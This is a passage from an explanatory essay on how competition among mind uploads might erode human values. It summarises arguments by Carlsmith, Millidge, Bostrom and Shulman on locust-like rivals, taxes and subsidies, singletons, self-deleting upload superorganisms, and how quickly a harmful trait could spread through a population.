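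Uploads might avoid the recurring cost by having other programs do the work. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values protect. A parent can hire a security guard to protect a child, and the guard doesn't have to love the child. An upload could likewise own a business run by efficient programs with no human character, and spend some of the profits on its own life.

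This cost need not compound for a single upload. Suppose it owns data centres worth $1.5 billion, which return 5% a year after expenses. It earns $75 million in the first year and spends $15 million a year on running itself, while a rival with the same assets reinvests everything. Spending $15 million a year for ever is equivalent to giving up $300 million, a fifth of its assets, at the start. The upload's business would keep growing and would approach 80% of the rival's size. But the upload would need secure property rights and programs that remained loyal. If every new worker also had to be human-like, the cost would rise with the size of the business and the gap would keep widening.

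### Rivals that want only to grow

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can harm good values. In an arms race, all the participants would prefer to spend less on weapons, so they can all gain from a binding agreement. An agreement won't help against rivals that value the race for its own sake, which he calls "locusts". A locust-like civilisation might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a rival that wanted to turn everything into paper clips would not do that, because it would need the matter. In a network, a program with locust-like values might wear out its hardware to make copies slightly sooner.

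The strategy-stealing assumption can also fail against more ordinary rivals. Carlsmith gives several examples:

- They may be willing to lie, cheat and steal.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny.
- Agents with good values may have to protect vulnerable biological humans.
- Rivals that don't care what their descendants value can save the expense of preventing their values from changing.
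- Some values may be easier to persuade others to adopt.
- Less reflective agents may act faster, even if they would regret it on reflection.

Several of these would apply to uploads. An owner willing to torture copies could try experiments that a decent owner would refuse. A lineage that ran no overseers would have more processing time for copies. Carlsmith admits that he can choose whichever rival makes the assumption look worst, and that this rival might not be among the real competitors. Whether such rivals would win also depends on how easily others could defend themselves. A commenter on the talk gave perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would mostly have the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about space warfare, and neither he nor the commenter has direct evidence about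 it.

Even a world of locusts might contain some of what people value. Locusts would need intelligence to build spacecraft, and consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself and the world, though Carlsmith considers this an open question. He is less hopeful that pleasure would survive, and he notes that creatures that cooperate for advantage are often not nice to the weak.

### Would competition reward kindness?

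Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more optimistic about competition. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he points out that human values came from fierce competition. Affection helps people keep allies, anger discourages cheats, and curiosity leads people to discover things. He thinks many societies of competing minds would need something similar, so human values may be less specific to humans than they seem.

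He also doubts that competition would leave only one kind of mind. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete intensely for light and food in water that is much the same everywhere. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a species' advantage shrinks as it becomes very common, because others then gain more by adapting to exploit or counter it. Among uploads, this might preserve a variety of characters, though some or all of them might not be likeable.

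Game theory can show when honesty earns more than cheating. Suppose that two traders each earn 3 from a deal if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the honest trader earns nothing. In a single deal, cheating earns more. Let w be the chance that each deal is followed by another, and suppose that a trader who has been cheated cheats that partner in every later deal. Honest traders each earn 3/(1 − w) on average over all their deals, while a trader who cheats from the start earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Honesty therefore earns more if w is greater than one half.

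To benefit from this, traders have to recognise each other when they meet again. An upload could make a copy to commit a fraud, take the money and delete the copy, so other uploads would need to hold the whole lineage responsible. They would also have to deal with copies that a thief had stolen and forced to cheat.

Millidge lists other conditions for cooperative values to evolve. The parties must have roughly equal power, since one that can beat all the others together has little need for allies. They must benefit from working together and be able to communicate well. They must also lack the computing power to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them. Humans rely on simple rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work this out. An unedited upload couldn't either, but it might rent a program that could.

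Some values could also become unnecessary if cooperation worked very well. If minds could read one another's code, deception might become impossible, and the feelings that help people detect and punish cheats would have little use. Minds might merge instead of trading. Millidge regards some of these outcomes as possibly good, but they would change what uploads were like. Even if cooperation were stable, powerful uploads would have little reason to support one that had nothing to offer them.

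### Making human character pay

If human-like minds would lose under the existing rules, Bostrom suggests changing the rules. A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their faculties, but it would lose whatever the outsourcing would have produced. He prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their human faculties. People would then outsource only where it brought the greatest returns.

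Suppose a human-like upload earns $100 an hour, a stripped-down one earns $110, and both cost the same to run. If there are equal numbers of each, a $5 hourly tax on the stripped-down minds can pay for a $5 hourly subsidy to the human-like ones. Both then have $105 an hour, so neither can afford more copies than the other.

The aim wouldn't be to eliminate every other kind of program. Bostrom compares many of them to the animals and plants that people find useful. Robots without feelings might enlarge the economy so much that human-like uploads would have more resources, even with a smaller share of the total.

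People who valued human-like minds could pay to support them without government involvement, but Bostrom gives three reasons why this might fail. First, more efficient minds might steal from them or influence the law in their own favour. Second, some descendants of human-like uploads might lose their values, and too few other minds might adopt those values to replace them. Third, everyone would benefit from a donation, whether or not they had contributed. A million uploads might all want human-like minds to exist in the distant future, but each could reasonably think its own money would make no difference.

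A single country would also struggle to maintain the subsidy. In the example, its uploads produce an average of $105 an hour, compared with $110 in a country where every upload is stripped down. If both reinvest what they can, the second country will grow faster. Selection would then favour countries that didn't protect human character. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution for long, because it would have no outside competitors.

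A singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a widely shared moral code that enforced itself. It might interfere little in daily life and allow a wide range of minds. But it would have to last, prevent internal challenges to its basic laws and recognise dangerous changes in time. If an oppressive regime took control of it, there would be no foreign power to defeat the regime and nowhere to flee. Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton could make global and permanent oppression more likely.

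He also considers whether human-like uploads could survive a conflict without a singleton. Each side in a war might need allies of both kinds of mind, so the two kinds would not necessarily fight each other. Advanced minds might also be able to prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance. Human-like uploads could then bargain for protection before a war began and keep it if their side won. But this would be a wasteful and dangerous way to reach the same result, since the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton.

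Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, at least from minds that want only to grow. But he warns that these limits could lead to totalitarian rule, stagnation or an incompetent monopoly that suppresses anyone who might do better. He compares the limits to Cronus eating his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

### Armies of one person

Shulman describes how uploads might build a singleton themselves. He calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He thinks owners might get several times as much work from an upload by making a well-rested copy for each short task and deleting the copy afterwards. Most people would try to escape deletion, but members of a superorganism would accept it.

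Some people might already be willing to live this way. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. An upload who took the first view might accept deletion as long as another copy continued. Others might be willing to die for a cause, as some soldiers are.

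Such a group could keep its members' values from drifting:

1. It saves one upload whose values it trusts.
2. It tests copies in staged situations and examines their emulation software for signs of disloyalty.
3. It makes as many copies as it needs from the same saved state.
4. After a short period of work, it deletes each copy and starts a fresh one, before experience has changed the copy's values.

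A government could staff its army, courts and police with these copies. It might have one observer for every other resident. Shulman says this could support a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The procedure works equally well whatever values the saved upload has.

Two countries that didn't trust each other could also use copies to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies of its own trusted upload to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside a program whose code both sides could examine, and its members could send only short public messages. After each inspection, the team would return to its saved state and forget any secrets it had seen. Each member could still warn the outside world about a violation. Shulman suggests that countries could expand this arrangement until it became a singleton.

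The team would work only if its software were secure and the original uploads were trustworthy. Members copied from the same saved state would also share any weakness. Another danger is what Millidge calls "mind cancer", in which part of a larger mind begins to reproduce for its own sake. Regular resets would make this less likely, but whoever controlled the saved state could still change every member at once.

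Superorganisms could also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy another country but lead to retaliation that killed 90% of the attackers. People who cared about their own survival would see this as a disaster, but superorganisms might see it as routine deletion, since they could use the spoils to build new hardware and quickly replace the lost members.

The group also may not preserve much of a human life. The saved file might contain a generous and funny person, but each copy made from it might work for an hour and then be deleted. Before any treaty was in place, competition could also force superorganisms to adopt alterations that raised productivity but might change their values. Shulman advises choosing, testing and educating the earliest uploads carefully, while people still have the most influence over what follows.

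### One large loss or many small ones

How well any of these rules would work depends on whether minds lose their humanity all at once or gradually. If consciousness depended on a single mechanism, inspectors could check whether each upload still had it, provided they knew what to look for and people agreed that it mattered. If different groups chose to protect different traits, the groups would compete, and some of the traits might still disappear.

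Gradual loss would be harder to prevent because each step could look like a good trade. An upload offered twice as much of everything it enjoys in exchange for one millionth of the traits it values might well accept, and then accept the next offer too. After many such trades, little of the original mind might remain, though no single trade would stand out as the one to ban.

A world authority that wanted to catch every small violation would have to inspect almost all software and understand it well enough that no one could hide a violation. The history of computer security suggests this would be difficult. International agreements work best when countries agree on the harm and can detect violations easily. They have largely eliminated the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, but have done much less to cut carbon emissions.

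The authority might not need to catch every violation, though. Most laws keep crime at a tolerable level without eliminating it, and punishing drunk drivers works better than banning alcohol. Uploads could do nothing as long as rule-breakers made up only 1% of the population, and act if that share grew.

The time available to act would depend on how many more copies the rule-breakers left than everyone else. By the formula for the spread of a trait, a variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation takes about 241 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 10%. At 22 hours per generation, that is more than seven months. A variant that leaves twice as many copies needs only about three and a half generations, or just over three days. Officials running at 260 times human speed would experience those three days as more than two years, but they would still have to wait for networks to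 carry their messages and for people to switch off machines.

Tolerance would therefore be safest if changes to existing uploads were small and each brought only a slight advantage. It would be much riskier if a trait used so much processing that minds without it could multiply far faster. Even small changes could be a problem if the authority counted only uploads that had clearly broken a rule, because most uploads might lose a few human traits each year without ever being counted in the 1%.
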